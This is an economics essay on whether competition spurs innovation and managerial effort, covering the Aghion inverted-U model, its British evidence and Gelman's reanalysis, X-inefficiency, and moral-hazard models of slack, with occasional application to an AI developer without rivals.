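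Igami collected 1,378 yearly records of individual firms from a trade publication and modelled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Each year, firms in the model decide whether to enter, leave, carry on or adopt the new drive, anticipating what their rivals will do. Igami then switched off one motive at a time. In the working paper, the gap between newcomers and incumbents is the difference in the share of each group that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the early years. The gap was 10.3 percentage points in the full model.

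To remove the replacement effect, Igami split each incumbent into a division that sold old drives and an independent venture that could develop new ones. The gap fell to 5.3 points. When incumbents instead ignored the chance to pre-empt rivals, the gap grew to about 16.5 points, 59% more than the original gap. So the replacement effect widened the gap, and the motive to pre-empt rivals narrowed it by roughly as much. The published version of the study estimates a larger replacement effect, which explains at least 57% of the gap.

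Managers and engineers often blame such delays on the habits of large organizations. Igami's estimates cast doubt on that as the main cause, because adopting the new drive cost incumbents less than half of what it cost newcomers, although the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry. The incumbents' existing sales, rather than their costs, can explain much of the delay.

Pre-emption also shows in the timing of adoption. An incumbent's estimated chance of adopting the new drive in a given year rose to 37% by 1988, just before demand grew rapidly, and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, so becoming another producer was not worth the cost. The 59% increase in the gap is the nearest measured counterpart to the fall from 525 to 225 in the worked example, but the match is rough because Igami's incumbents still had many competitors and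 the simulation removed other strategic motives along with pre-emption.

Igami and Uetake (2016) later studied the same industry from 1996 to 2015, as it shrank from a dozen global producers to three. They found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation. Their simulations suggested that authorities should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain.

### What Arrow and Schumpeter have in common

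Shapiro argues that Arrow's and Schumpeter's views are compatible once it is clear what each was describing, and he reduces their arguments to three principles, which he calls contestability, appropriability and synergies. Contestability is the extent to which a firm can gain or protect profitable sales by offering customers something better. Appropriability is the share of an invention's benefits that the inventor can keep. Synergies arise when a firm combines assets that are more useful together, such as a research team and the factory that can use its results. The first two principles affect a firm's incentive to innovate, and synergies affect its ability to do so.

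Arrow's monopolist has a weak incentive to innovate because it would make most of its sales even without innovating. Success would bring Schumpeter's innovators a large market that they could hold long enough to profit, so their incentive is strong. On this reading, a firm can have a high market share after an invention even if competition was fierce before it.

Shapiro applies the principles to a merger that the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed in 2003 and 2004. Genzyme and Novazyme were the only two companies developing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The commission let them merge, and its chairman, Timothy Muris, argued that economists had established no general causal relationship between competition and innovation. Shapiro accepts that statement but thinks it was the wrong test. Without the merger, the first company to succeed would have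 created a market, and the second could have won part of it with a sufficiently better treatment. Shapiro would have presumed that the merger harmed innovation unless the companies could show that combining made them better at research or let them keep more of its benefits.

An AI project without rivals would have high appropriability, since nobody could copy its work in time to matter. It might also have strong synergies if it had brought together the best researchers and the most computing power. But its contestability would be low, because few customers would leave if it stopped improving its system. It could still attract people who did not yet use AI and charge existing customers more for a better system, so commercial alignment would have to pay for itself almost entirely through new sales and higher prices.

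## Does innovation rise and then fall as competition grows?

Arrow argued that a monopolist has little reason to innovate because it already earns a profit, while Schumpeter argued that firms innovate only if they can expect to profit from it. If both forces are at work, more competition could speed up innovation in some industries and slow it down in others. Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues combined the two in one model in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), and concluded that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. Since Aghion and his co-author Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, commentators have applied this curve to AI. Whether it applies to a developer without rivals depends on what "low competition" means in the model.

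### Leaders, laggards and equals

Every industry in the model has two firms that sell the same product. Each innovation moves a firm one step up in technology and lowers its unit cost. Either the firms are neck and neck, with the same technology, or one leads by a step.

A leader sets its price at the laggard's unit cost, so the laggard earns nothing and the leader earns a profit, π. Neck-and-neck firms earn nothing if they undercut each other down to cost, and half of π each if they collude perfectly. Aghion and colleagues define competition by where the firms fall between these extremes. Its level, c, is one minus the fraction of π that each neck-and-neck firm earns, so it runs from 0.5, when they collude perfectly, to 1, when they compete away all their profit. A leader and a laggard never collude, so c doesn't affect what either earns while the gap lasts.

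A firm pays n²/2 for research to innovate at an average rate of n steps per unit of time, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. A laggard also copies the leader's technology at an average rate h, even if it spends nothing on research.

In their model, Aghion and colleagues assumed for simplicity that whenever a leader takes another step, the laggard immediately learns to copy the leader's previous technology. The lead therefore never grows beyond one step, and leaders do no research because they would gain nothing from it. Without some limit on the gap, the researchers could not have solved the model with pen and paper.

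### Two opposite reactions to competition

When a neck-and-neck firm moves a step ahead, its profit rises by cπ, from (1 − c)π to π. More competition lowers its profit before the innovation but not after it. Aghion and colleagues call the resulting incentive to innovate the escape-competition effect. It is the reverse of the replacement effect, because competition removes the existing profit that discouraged Arrow's monopolist from innovating.

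A laggard earns nothing. One step brings it level with the leader, where it earns (1 − c)π. More competition shrinks that reward, which discourages laggards from innovating. This is called the Schumpeterian effect.

Each firm increases its research until a little more would cost as much as it could expect to gain. For firms that value future profits as highly as present ones, this gives a neck-and-neck firm an innovation rate of

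n = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

and a laggard a rate of

m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

from its own research, on top of the copying rate h. When competition rises, n rises and m falls. The laggard's rate depends on competition only through n: the harder equals work to get ahead, the less it is worth becoming one of them. Even at c = 1, when drawing level brings no immediate profit, laggards still do some research, because drawing level gives them a chance to take the lead later.

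### How the mix of industries produces the hump

These two reactions alone do not determine what happens to innovation as a whole, because that depends on how many industries are in each condition. An industry with neck-and-neck firms gains a leader at a rate of 2n, since either firm can make the step. An industry with a leader becomes level again at a rate of m + h. In the long run the two flows must balance. If u is the share of industries that have a leader, then

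u(m + h) = 2(1 − u)n

and total innovation per industry is

I = 4n(m + h) / (2n + m + h).

Half of that total consists of laggards catching up, because every step ahead is eventually followed by one that closes the gap.

Suppose that a leader's profit is 1 and the copying rate is 0.3. (In the original model a leader's profit is a fraction of its revenue and so stays below 1, but a profit of 0.25 and a copying rate of 0.15 would give the same curve at half the height.) The formulas then yield:

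| Competition (c) | Neck-and-neck firm's rate (n) | Laggard's own rate (m) | Industries with a leader | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.744 | 0.582 | 63% | 1.107 |
| 0.6 | 0.836 | 0.534 | 67% | 1.113 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.458 | 73% | 1.099 |
| 1 | 1.146 | 0.399 | 77% | 1.071 |

Total innovation rises and then falls as competition grows, but only slightly. It rises by half a percent to a peak at a competition level of about 0.6, then falls by less than 4%.

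Innovation eventually falls because the mix of industries changes. If the share of industries with a leader stayed at 63% as competition increased, total innovation would rise steadily from 1.107 to about 1.29, because the extra effort of equals would outweigh the lost effort of laggards. But when equals innovate faster, one of them pulls ahead sooner. Industries therefore spend more time with an idle leader and a discouraged laggard, and the innovation lost this way eventually exceeds the gain from equals' extra effort.

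With a leader's profit of 1, the model produces a hump only if the copying rate is between about 0.19 and 0.66. Innovation only falls as competition increases if copying is slower, and only rises if it is faster. This is because easy copying keeps firms technologically close, and close firms innovate more as competition increases. Since the model can produce a rising line, a falling line or a hump, it is hard to refute by the shape of the curve alone. Researchers can also check its predictions that the average technological gap between firms should widen as competition increases, and that the hump should be steeper in industries where firms are more evenly matched.

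### The British study

Aghion and colleagues had found the hump in British data and built the model to explain it. Their sample contained 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in seventeen broad industries, from 1973 to 1994. It included every listed firm whose name began with A to L and every firm that did a lot of research, except those with missing data or large mergers. They averaged the firms in each industry for each year, which gave 354 observations.

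They measured innovation by the firms' US patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. To measure competition, they took each firm's operating profit, subtracted an estimated cost of capital, and divided by sales to get a profit margin. An industry's level of competition was one minus its average margin, so a value of 1 meant firms earned nothing beyond their costs.

They then fitted a curve that allowed for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year. The estimated peak is at a competition level of about 0.947, or an average margin of about 5%. That is close to the median industry, so the sample had plenty of observations on both sides. Compared with the peak, the curve gives 31% fewer weighted patents at the most competitive end of the sample (0.99) and 70% fewer at the least competitive end (0.87). This hump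 is far more pronounced than the one in the worked case.

Such a correlation could mislead, because innovation also affects competition. A firm that makes a major discovery may earn a high margin for years, which would make its industry look uncompetitive. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition that had little to do with innovation: the privatizations of the Thatcher governments, the European single market programme, and cases in which the Monopolies and Mergers Commission had forced an industry to change. These reforms reached different industries in different years. The hump remained much the same after they corrected for the problem using the reforms and data on the same industries in France and the United States.

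The two further predictions also fitted the data. Productivity varied more between firms in more competitive industries, and the hump was steeper in industries where firms had more similar productivity. When the researchers measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the estimates again formed a hump, but the result was not statistically significant. Few British firms reported their research spending before 1990.

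### Is the hump really in the British data?

After the 2025 Nobel prize, the statistician Andrew Gelman went back to the 2005 study. In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners*, Gelman (2025) suspected that the choice of curve had created the hump, because Aghion and colleagues had fitted a quadratic, which has to bend back down somewhere. One of Gelman's readers illustrated the problem by fitting a quadratic to the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100. The fitted curve peaked at about 82 and then fell, even though logarithms never stop rising.

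Bloom had posted the data online, so Gelman could test this suspicion. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), Gelman replaced the quadratic with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, each of which could slope up or down. The line on the right sloped down in all 4,000 of the simulated curves that Gelman drew to represent the uncertainty, whereas it would have been flat if innovation merely levelled off. Gelman concluded that the hump was there after all, though the original team had been somewhat lucky to find it with a quadratic.

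However, the hump shows clearly only after an adjustment for differences between industries, so it mostly reflects how each industry's patents changed as its own margins changed. Some of those changes look strange. For example, electricity and gas companies had no patents for several years and then suddenly had many. In a shorter write-up, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman attributed the result's robustness to an assumption he shared with the original team, that the curve has the same shape in all seventeen industries. He also still doubted that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

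Juan Correa had raised a different objection more than a decade earlier in *Innovation and competition: An unstable relationship* (2012). He split the same data at 1982, when the United States created a special court for patent appeals. The British study relied on American patents, and other researchers had argued that the court made these easier to get and lowered their quality. Correa found that innovation rose with competition up to 1982 and had no relationship with it afterwards.

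The second half of that finding is weaker than it sounds. In Correa's doctoral thesis, *Innovation & Competition in a Memory Process* (2011), the estimates for 1983 to 1994 still trace a hump with a peak near 0.93, but the margin of error is too wide to tell it from a flat line, which is unsurprising with only 194 observations. The thesis casts more serious doubt on using policy reforms to correct the estimates, which works only if the reforms affected patents solely by changing competition. Privatization, for instance, often aims to cut costs, so it could spur innovation directly. Correa tested this condition and rejected it for the original team's full set of 36 variables. With the nine variables that passed the test, the hump turned into a decline, but Correa warned that these nine predicted competition too weakly to put much trust in the result.

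The hump in the British data is therefore not an artefact of the quadratic, but whether competition caused it is much less certain.

### Different shapes in other countries

Studies of American data have found three different patterns. Aamir Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found that innovation at listed manufacturing firms declined mildly as competition increased. To isolate the effect of competition, Hashmi used exchange-rate movements, which change the prices of foreign rivals' goods for reasons unrelated to any one industry's research. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, found faster technological progress in more competitive industries, whether measured by patents or productivity. Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, used several measures of innovation and found that it rose and then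 fell as competition increased, as in the British data.

Hashmi suggests that the American results differ from the British ones because American firms are further apart technologically. More of them would then be laggards, and in the model competition discourages laggards from innovating. Hashmi changed the model to allow wider gaps, showed that it could then produce a decline as well as a hump, and found evidence that firms in British industries were more evenly matched. He acknowledged that differences in the data could also be responsible. That possibility deserves more weight now, because differences between Britain and America cannot explain why studies of America disagree with each other.

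Correa's thesis offers a theoretical reason to expect innovation to keep rising as competition grows. Aghion and colleagues assume that past success has no effect on a firm's chance of innovating again. Correa instead assumes that a firm that has just innovated finds the next innovation easier. A laggard then has more to gain from a first success, firms in an industry stay level for longer, and innovation does not fall.

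*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, a 2021 review by Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen, lists studies that support the inverted-U in France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and South Africa, and others that question it in Sweden, Japan and the United States. A Spanish study found a positive relationship, which its authors attributed to the threat of bankruptcy. A laggard that may have to close has a reason to innovate that the original model omits. Griffith and Van Reenen judged that the inverted-U had "held up reasonably well", but that the relationship is on average more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so this verdict is not neutral, though its second half concedes a good deal.

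Newer tests have not ended the disagreement. Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2025) found a hump among the companies that spent the most on research worldwide between 2007 and 2016, though the results differed between manufacturing and services and between established firms and new entrants. Pinheiro and Sousa (2025), in *Is there an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation in Brazil?*, also found a hump, but it became a steadily rising line when they grouped the same firms into broader industries. Because the result depends on how industries are defined, it is a poor guide to where any particular market lies on the curve.

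*Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) measures the reward for innovating rather than the amount of innovation. It uses share prices to estimate what a newly granted patent is worth to its owner. When two of a firm's competitors announced a merger, patents granted to the firm just afterwards were worth 2.8% more than those granted just before. Mergers between companies in different lines of business had no such effect. This supports Schumpeter's point that competition reduces the reward, but the effect is modest, and the comparison does not show whether firms did more research as a result.

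### Imports from China and laboratory markets

China's rise as an exporter was closer to a natural experiment because it exposed some Western industries to strong new competition and left others almost untouched. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, followed listed American companies from 1991 to 2007. An American industry might import more because of its own troubles, so they based their estimates on the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. For each percentage point of market share that Chinese goods gained in an industry, its firms' research spending fell by about 1% and their worldwide sales by about 0.8%. Patents also fell, once the researchers adjusted for existing trends such as the boom in computer patents.

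Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen had reported in 2016 that European firms facing more Chinese competition innovated more, the opposite of the American result. Autor and colleagues suggest, as Hashmi did, that the results differ because American industries have wider gaps between leaders and laggards. In support, they show that the damage in the United States was concentrated among firms that were already less productive and less profitable, which fits the model's account of discouraged laggards. However, patents fell roughly in proportion to sales, staff and capital, so American firms may simply have shrunk without becoming less inclined to innovate for their size.

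Philippe Aghion, Stefan Bechtold, Lea Cassar and Holger Herz published two laboratory experiments in 2018 in which they set the level of competition themselves. Participants paid for a chance to move their imaginary firm up a step. When the experimenters increased competition by lowering the earnings of firms at the same level, neck-and-neck participants invested more and laggards invested less, especially when they had little time left to benefit. Fewer pairs stayed level. These results match the model's predictions about behaviour. They are good evidence that the two effects exist, but they can't show how large the effects are in a real industry or whether together they make innovation rise and then fall as competition grows.

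### Why a lone leader is not on the curve

Many people take the left end of the curve to represent monopoly. For example, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, cites Aghion's work in *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* as showing that innovation is less common under "absolute monopoly" than among a few competing firms. On that reading, an AI project without rivals would sit at the far left of the curve and innovate little.

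But no industry in the model has only one firm. At the left end, two firms with the same technology have agreed not to undercut each other, though either could still pull ahead. The nearest real counterpart is a cartel, and even the evidence on cartels does not fit the model easily. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 2020 study of prosecuted American cartels by Hyo Kang, who found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after the authorities had broken them up. Kang attributed this to easier finances.

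The British data don't cover monopoly either. Industries' average margins in the sample ran from under 1% to 13%, with the highest in office and computing machinery in 1973. The monopolist in the earlier example, which charges 80 for something that costs 60, has a margin of 25%. The British firms could have included a real monopolist, but its margin would have been averaged with those of other firms in a broad industry.

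A second misreading confuses competition with closeness, which are separate in the model and tend to move in opposite directions. AI World, in *The real cost of AI* (2026), described innovation as peaking when firms are neck and neck, and placed the United States and China near that ideal. But perfectly matched firms can collude, and the harder they compete, the less time they spend as equals. In the worked case, the share of industries with a leader rises from 63% under perfect collusion to 77% under full competition. If AI developers resemble the model's firms in this respect, an intense race between equals is one way a project with a clear lead could come about.

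The model still doesn't predict what that project would do next. In the model, a leader does no research because the laggard instantly copies the leader's previous technology. That assumption fails for an uncontested AI project, which by definition nobody can copy in time to matter, so the zero-research result doesn't carry over.

Results are mixed in models that allow longer leads. In Goettler and Gordon's simulation of the processor industry without cross-licensing, the leader cut its research once the laggard had given up. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) assumes that innovation is more expensive for followers the further behind they are. Each further step then makes the leader harder to catch, which gives it a reason to keep innovating that the 2005 model rules out, though that reason would weaken once the lead was safe.

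Cavenaile and colleagues found a hump within industries as well as across them. A firm's innovation first rises and then falls as its sales grow relative to those of its competitors, which suggests that very dominant firms ease off. This evidence is closer to the case of a lone leader than the British curve is. Griffith and Van Reenen also cite research that found a substantial increase in innovation after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But a firm with a large share of sales still has competitors, and a break-up changes much more than the pressure on the original firm, so neither finding isolates the effect of a lead that nobody can close.

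Arrow's calculation for a secure monopolist therefore still applies to the owner of an uncontested project. Like the published 2005 model, it assumes that the firm does whatever is most profitable. In the 2002 draft of their paper, Aghion and colleagues also predicted that firms under heavier pressure from debt would innovate more, and that this would matter most where competition was weak. They reported that British patent data supported this. Debt makes it more dangerous for managers to pass up opportunities, even though it does not make an invention more profitable.

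## Why might managers without rivals work less hard?

If debt does make firms innovate more, some managers must have been holding back, because debt could not push managers to innovate more if they already did whatever was most profitable. John Hicks had suggested a reason in 1935, when he called a quiet life the best of all monopoly profits. He argued that the strain of effort rises steeply as people work harder, so a monopolist may well stop short of the greatest possible profit.

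The profit a monopolist loses through slack depends on what it neglects. In the market used earlier, a monopolist with a unit cost of 60 does best by selling 20 units at 80, which earns 400. If it doesn't bother to find the best price and charges 82, it sells 18 units and still earns 396, because profit hardly changes near its peak. Careless production reduces profit much more. If the unit cost rises from 60 to 63, the monopolist can earn at most about 342, which is 14% below 400.

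A competitive firm whose costs drifted like that would spend 63 to make what it sells for 60, and would soon close. A monopolist survives, but its owner gives up 58 of profit. An owner who runs the business can choose to trade that profit for a quiet life, but when hired managers run it, they get the quiet life and the owner loses the profit.

### Leibenstein's two sets of numbers

In 1966, economists usually measured the harm from monopoly by the purchases that high prices discourage. Leibenstein collected the estimates and found them tiny. One put the US loss in 1929 at 0.07% of national product, and another put the loss in 1954 at 0.01%. Even extreme assumptions give a small figure. If monopolies produced half of all output, charged 20% too much and therefore sold 30% less, the loss would be half of 20% times 30%, applied to half the economy, or 1.5% of national product. Monopoly prices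 seemed to be only about 8% too high, which would reduce the loss to about 0.25%.

This method assumes that every firm already produces as cheaply as it can. If firms do not, the waste affects every unit they make. If a third of industries are monopolies, their costs need to be only 0.3% higher than under competition for the waste to reach 0.1% of national product, which is as much as the usual estimates of the loss from high prices. Leibenstein thought managers could save far more than 0.3% if they had to.

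Much of the evidence came from the International Labour Organization's missions to factories, where experts rearranged machines, changed working methods and cut waste without buying new equipment. The labour needed per unit fell by 43% in refrigerator assembly in Israel, by 29% in radio assembly in Indonesia and by 5% in cigarette-making in Thailand. A study of 600 consulting jobs in Britain found that productivity rose by an average of 53%. In Egypt, workers at one oil refinery for years produced nearly twice as much as workers at another less than half a mile away. New managers then began to improve the less productive one quickly with the same workforce.

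Leibenstein recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982) that the paper began because a research assistant had too little to do. They read consultants' reports that economists normally ignored, and kept finding managers who never adopted improvements that seemed to cost nothing. By 1982, Leibenstein put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times the loss from misallocated resources.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds because it compares savings at individual factories with losses averaged over whole economies. Leibenstein conceded in the 1966 paper that nobody had shown the factories to be typical, and he didn't sort them by how much competition they faced. The reports are good evidence that firms waste a lot, but they provide little evidence about whether monopolists waste more. The closest evidence he offered on that question was a survey of 77 companies, two-thirds of which had been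 forced into research for defensive reasons.

### Why people have room to slacken

In Leibenstein's explanation, employment contracts fix pay and hours but rarely specify how hard or how well someone must work. That depends on custom, supervision and the employee's own judgement. Nobody knows exactly how much a firm's people and machines could produce, so a shortfall is hard to notice. Firms also cannot simply buy some of what they need, above all good management. People therefore have some choice over their effort, and Leibenstein argued that where competition is weak, many of them work less hard to feel less pressure and get on better with their colleagues.

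In this account, even strong competition may leave some slack. Leibenstein supposed that firms judge their costs by the industry's average in the previous period. Suppose each firm gets its unit cost down to 30 plus half of the previous period's average. If the average starts at 100, it falls to 80, then 70, then 65, and eventually settles at 60, even if every firm could have produced for 50.

Some of the examples have little to do with laziness. Experiments during the First World War and later showed that workers often produced more in total when employers cut the working day from ten hours to eight. Any firm could have found this out for itself, but employers were not curious enough to check. Governments paid for most of the research, and unions and legislation brought the shorter day.

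### Stigler's objection

George Stigler, Leibenstein's most prominent critic, argued in 1976 that X-inefficiency was an illusion. People who work less hard produce fewer goods but enjoy more leisure, and a slow factory may be safer or more pleasant. If economists counted these benefits as outputs too, much of the supposed waste would disappear. Stigler attributed the rest to ignorance and mistakes. A firm that doesn't know of a better method can still be minimizing its costs with the methods it knows, and learning about others is expensive.

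Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, replied that X-inefficiency comes from incomplete contracts, people's discretion over their effort, and behaviour that does not maximize anything, rather than from a lack of information. A dictionary entry, *X-Efficiency* (Leibenstein, 2008), separates the concept from the theory meant to explain it. Someone can therefore accept that firms commonly waste resources and still reject Leibenstein's explanation.

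Part of the disagreement was about terminology. Stigler could call a manager's leisure an output, but an owner who has paid for the manager's work still doesn't receive that work. If an AI project's safety work is not getting done, its owner will not care whether an economist would classify the shortfall as waste, but the cause still matters because the remedy depends on it.

Evidence could in principle distinguish these explanations. If ignorance is the problem, a firm that is shown a better method should improve and stay improved. But when the international experts returned to some firms in India and Pakistan a year or more later, the firms had gone back to their old methods. Other managers had seen a new method succeed in one part of a plant but never tried it in the rest. Managers in both cases must have known about the new method, though keeping it going may have taken work that the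 experts had been doing for them.

If Stigler is right that the "waste" is really leisure or pleasant conditions, cutting costs should make the staff worse off, and more of them should quit. At a textile mill in Lyallpur, Pakistan, better labour relations raised productivity by 30% while staff turnover fell by a fifth. This counts against his explanation, but it is only one mill. Similarly, if owners knowingly provide quiet jobs as a perk, managers should accept lower salaries for them. If quiet jobs pay as well as demanding ones, the owners are probably losing money on them.

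Stigler persuaded most economists with what Perelman calls a "combination of brilliance and bluster", although he had no evidence that X-inefficiency did not exist. Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, counted 55 studies from 1987 to 1996 whose results fitted Leibenstein's theory, and more than 100 from 1997 to 2011. Frantz, whom Leibenstein had asked to survey this literature, admitted that an economist committed to the standard theory could explain them all away. If the studies may also fit the standard theory, counting them does little to show which theory is right.

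### Paying for effort that the owner cannot see

In *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, a short paper written in 1983, Farrell complained that terms like X-inefficiency sidestepped the hard question of why a monopoly's owner would tolerate losing profit. Farrell's answer was that the owner can't see how hard the manager is working and can only pay for results, which also depend on luck. This problem, which economists call moral hazard, can produce slack even when everyone involved is maximizing.

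Suppose a project succeeds with a probability of 0.5 if its manager coasts and 0.8 if the manager works hard. The manager dislikes working hard as much as losing 10. The job is worth 60 more to the manager than the next best alternative, because of the standing and prospects it brings. The salary is already as low as it can go, so the owner can't cut it to offset a bonus.

Working hard raises the manager's chance of earning a bonus by 0.3, so the bonus must be at least 33.3 to make up for the effort, which the manager counts as a loss of 10. The owner then pays the bonus with a probability of 0.8, at an average cost of 26.7. Since the manager's effort raises the chance of success by 0.3, the bonus is worth offering only if success adds more than 88.9 to profit.

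If the owner could watch the manager and pay 10 for hard work, doing so would be worthwhile whenever success added more than 33.3 to profit. When success adds between 33.3 and 88.9, the owner and manager together would gain from hard work, but the owner does better by accepting less effort. A visiting expert would find the costs needlessly high, as Leibenstein's consultants did, even though neither the owner nor the manager has made a mistake. Competition can change this outcome by changing the cost of the bonus or the profit at stake.

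### What rivals reveal

Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on this problem. In his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explained that the best pay scheme rewards results that hard work makes more likely, as if they were statistical evidence of the manager's effort. Other information is worth using if and only if it adds evidence about what the manager did. Another firm's results can do that, because they help show whether conditions were easy or difficult.

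Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives* (1983), likened judging workers against one another to marking an exam of unknown difficulty. A teacher can grade students relative to their classmates, and if the class is large enough, the average mark shows how hard the exam was. The standard also adjusts automatically, because if a new technology makes a job easier for everyone, each person has to produce more to win the same prize. But Nalebuff and Stiglitz proved that when luck affects each worker independently, the comparison gives no information about effort and only adds risk.

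*Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets* (Ivars, 2026) derives formulas for the value of the comparison when two firms each employ a manager. Suppose the rival in the example also succeeds with a probability of 0.8, and the owner pays a bonus only if the owner's firm succeeds and the rival fails. The bonus must rise to 166.7 because the manager seldom wins it. If the two firms' luck is unrelated, the manager wins the bonus 16% of the time and it costs 26.7 on average, as before. If the firms share some of their luck, so that both fail 7% of the time instead of 4%, the manager wins the bonus only 13% of the time and its average cost falls to 21.7. The manager still gains as much from working hard, but the owner no longer rewards good luck that both firms had. Effort is now worth paying for if success adds more than 72.2.

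Farrell's example shows a much larger saving. A manager can choose between two production techniques at random or take the trouble to test one first. If each technique has an even chance of being cheap, a monopoly must pay a manager who dislikes risk about 2.1 times the outside wage, on average, to get the test done. Two competing firms need to pay only 1.65 times the outside wage. If each technique has just a one-in-ten chance of being cheap, and testing is more of a burden, the monopoly must pay over 4,000 times the outside wage and the competitors 2.7 times. A monopoly would not pay that much, so its manager chooses at random.

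The competing firms save money because both managers are choosing between the same two techniques. If one manager uses the expensive technique and the other has found the cheap one, the first can't have looked for it. A severe penalty for that outcome deters shirking and costs the firms nothing, since the outcome never happens when both managers look. Real comparisons rarely give such clear proof, and the managers might agree that neither will look.

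Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that comparison is useful only as a source of information, and that "Competition per se is worthless." If so, an owner without rivals could look for the same information elsewhere, for example by having two of its own AI teams work separately on one problem. But Holmström also warned that people who are compared with one another may stop cooperating, or may collude. Developers far behind the leader could still provide a comparison on older problems, but they would be less help with the newest systems. If the leader's safety team missed a flaw in one of these, it could plausibly say that nobody could have found it, and no other laboratory would have a result that showed otherwise.

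### Pressure through prices

*The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) presents a model in which competition limits slack through the price, even if the owner never looks at a rival's results. Suppose a manager must deliver a profit of 10 on each unit and sells at 30 with a unit cost of 20. A new technology then lowers every firm's cost to 12. If the price stayed at 30, the manager could waste 8 per unit and still meet the target. But rivals that maximize profit produce more when costs fall, which pushes the price down. If it falls to 24, the manager can waste only 2. Hart found that average slack is lower in such a market than under a monopoly run by a manager who faces the same kind of profit target.

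*Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack* (Scharfstein, 1988) shows that Hart's result, that competition reduces slack, can reverse under a different assumption about what managers want. Hart's managers need a certain income and don't value anything above it. If managers always value extra money, competition can increase slack. Few real managers stop caring about money at some fixed income, so Hart's result looks fragile. Scharfstein did not claim to have found the right model either, and concluded that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives.

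Rivals can also make a manager's effort harder to judge. A good manager may fail because a competitor happened to bring out a better product that year. *Competition, Managerial Slack, and Corporate Governance* (Golan, Parlour and Rajan, 2015) presents a model in which competition makes the firm's results a less reliable sign of what the manager did, so the firm has to pay more to induce effort. In Farrell's example, rivals have the opposite effect. Which effect is larger depends on whether rivals are mostly subject to the same luck as the firm or mostly add more luck to its results.

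### The threat of closure

Competition can also drive a badly run firm out of business, leaving its managers without jobs. Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, modelled this threat as a reason for managers to work hard that the owner does not have to pay for.

In the worked example, suppose the firm closes after 30% of failures. The manager's job is worth 60, so failure now costs the manager 18 on average, and the bonus needed falls from 33.3 to 15.3. The bonus then costs the owner 12.3 on average, so paying for effort is worthwhile if success adds more than 40.9 to profit, down from 88.9. If the firm closed after more than 56% of failures, the manager would work hard without any bonus. These figures leave out the owner's loss from closure, which would give the owner a further reason to pay for effort.

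The owner of a secure monopolist could try to get the same result by threatening to dismiss a manager who fails. If the manager believed 30% of failures would end in dismissal, the bonus would again be 15.3. But a threat from the market is easier to believe, because it does not depend on the owner's resolve. An owner may forgive a manager who seems to have been unlucky, or keep a poor one because replacements are scarce. Few people could run a leading AI project, so its managers might reasonably doubt they would lose their jobs over one failure.

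### What a cost saving is worth

Competition can frighten managers into working harder, but it can also reduce what the owner gains from their work. Suppose a manager's success cuts the unit cost by 5. A firm that sells 20 units gains 100. If new competitors reduce its sales to 7 units, it gains only 35. Even with the threat of closure, the bonus is worth offering only if the gain is more than 40.9, so the owner stops offering it and the manager works less hard.

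Competition doesn't always shrink the gain from cutting costs. Raith (2003), in *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives*, modeled firms that can enter and leave the market freely and found that the effect depends on why competition increases. If products become closer substitutes, a small cost advantage wins more customers from rivals, and falling prices drive some firms out, which leaves more sales for each survivor. Owners then offer stronger incentives to cut costs. They also do so when the market grows, but they offer weaker incentives when entering the market becomes cheaper. A study that measures competition only by the number of firms could therefore find that competition either strengthens or weakens incentives.

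The possible outcomes in the worked example are as follows:

| Situation | Chance of closure after failure | Profit that success adds | Profit needed to justify the bonus | Does the owner buy effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, large gain | 0 | 100 | 88.9 | Yes |
| No rivals, smaller gain | 0 | 80 | 88.9 | No |
| A few rivals | 0.3 | 60 | 40.9 | Yes |
| Many rivals | 0.3 | 35 | 40.9 | No |
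| Many rivals, closure more likely | 0.4 | 35 | 24.9 | Yes |

In a simple example, Schmidt found that managerial effort rises as the first competitors enter a monopolist's market and eventually falls when competition becomes too intense. This pattern applies to a monopoly that starts in the second row, with a slack manager. It resembles the inverted-U between competition and innovation, but it has a different cause and, unlike that curve, starts from an actual monopoly. In a monopoly that starts in the first row, the manager already works hard, so the arrival of rivals can only reduce effort.

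*The Effects of Competition on Executive Behavior* (Hermalin, 1992) also reaches an open conclusion, with a different argument. It identifies four ways competition affects executives, any of which could in theory increase or reduce slack. In one case, which is close to Hicks's remark, competition reduces slack by lowering executives' expected income, if they, like most people, take more leisure as they grow richer. By the same reasoning, the managers of a very profitable monopoly might work less because they expect to earn more.

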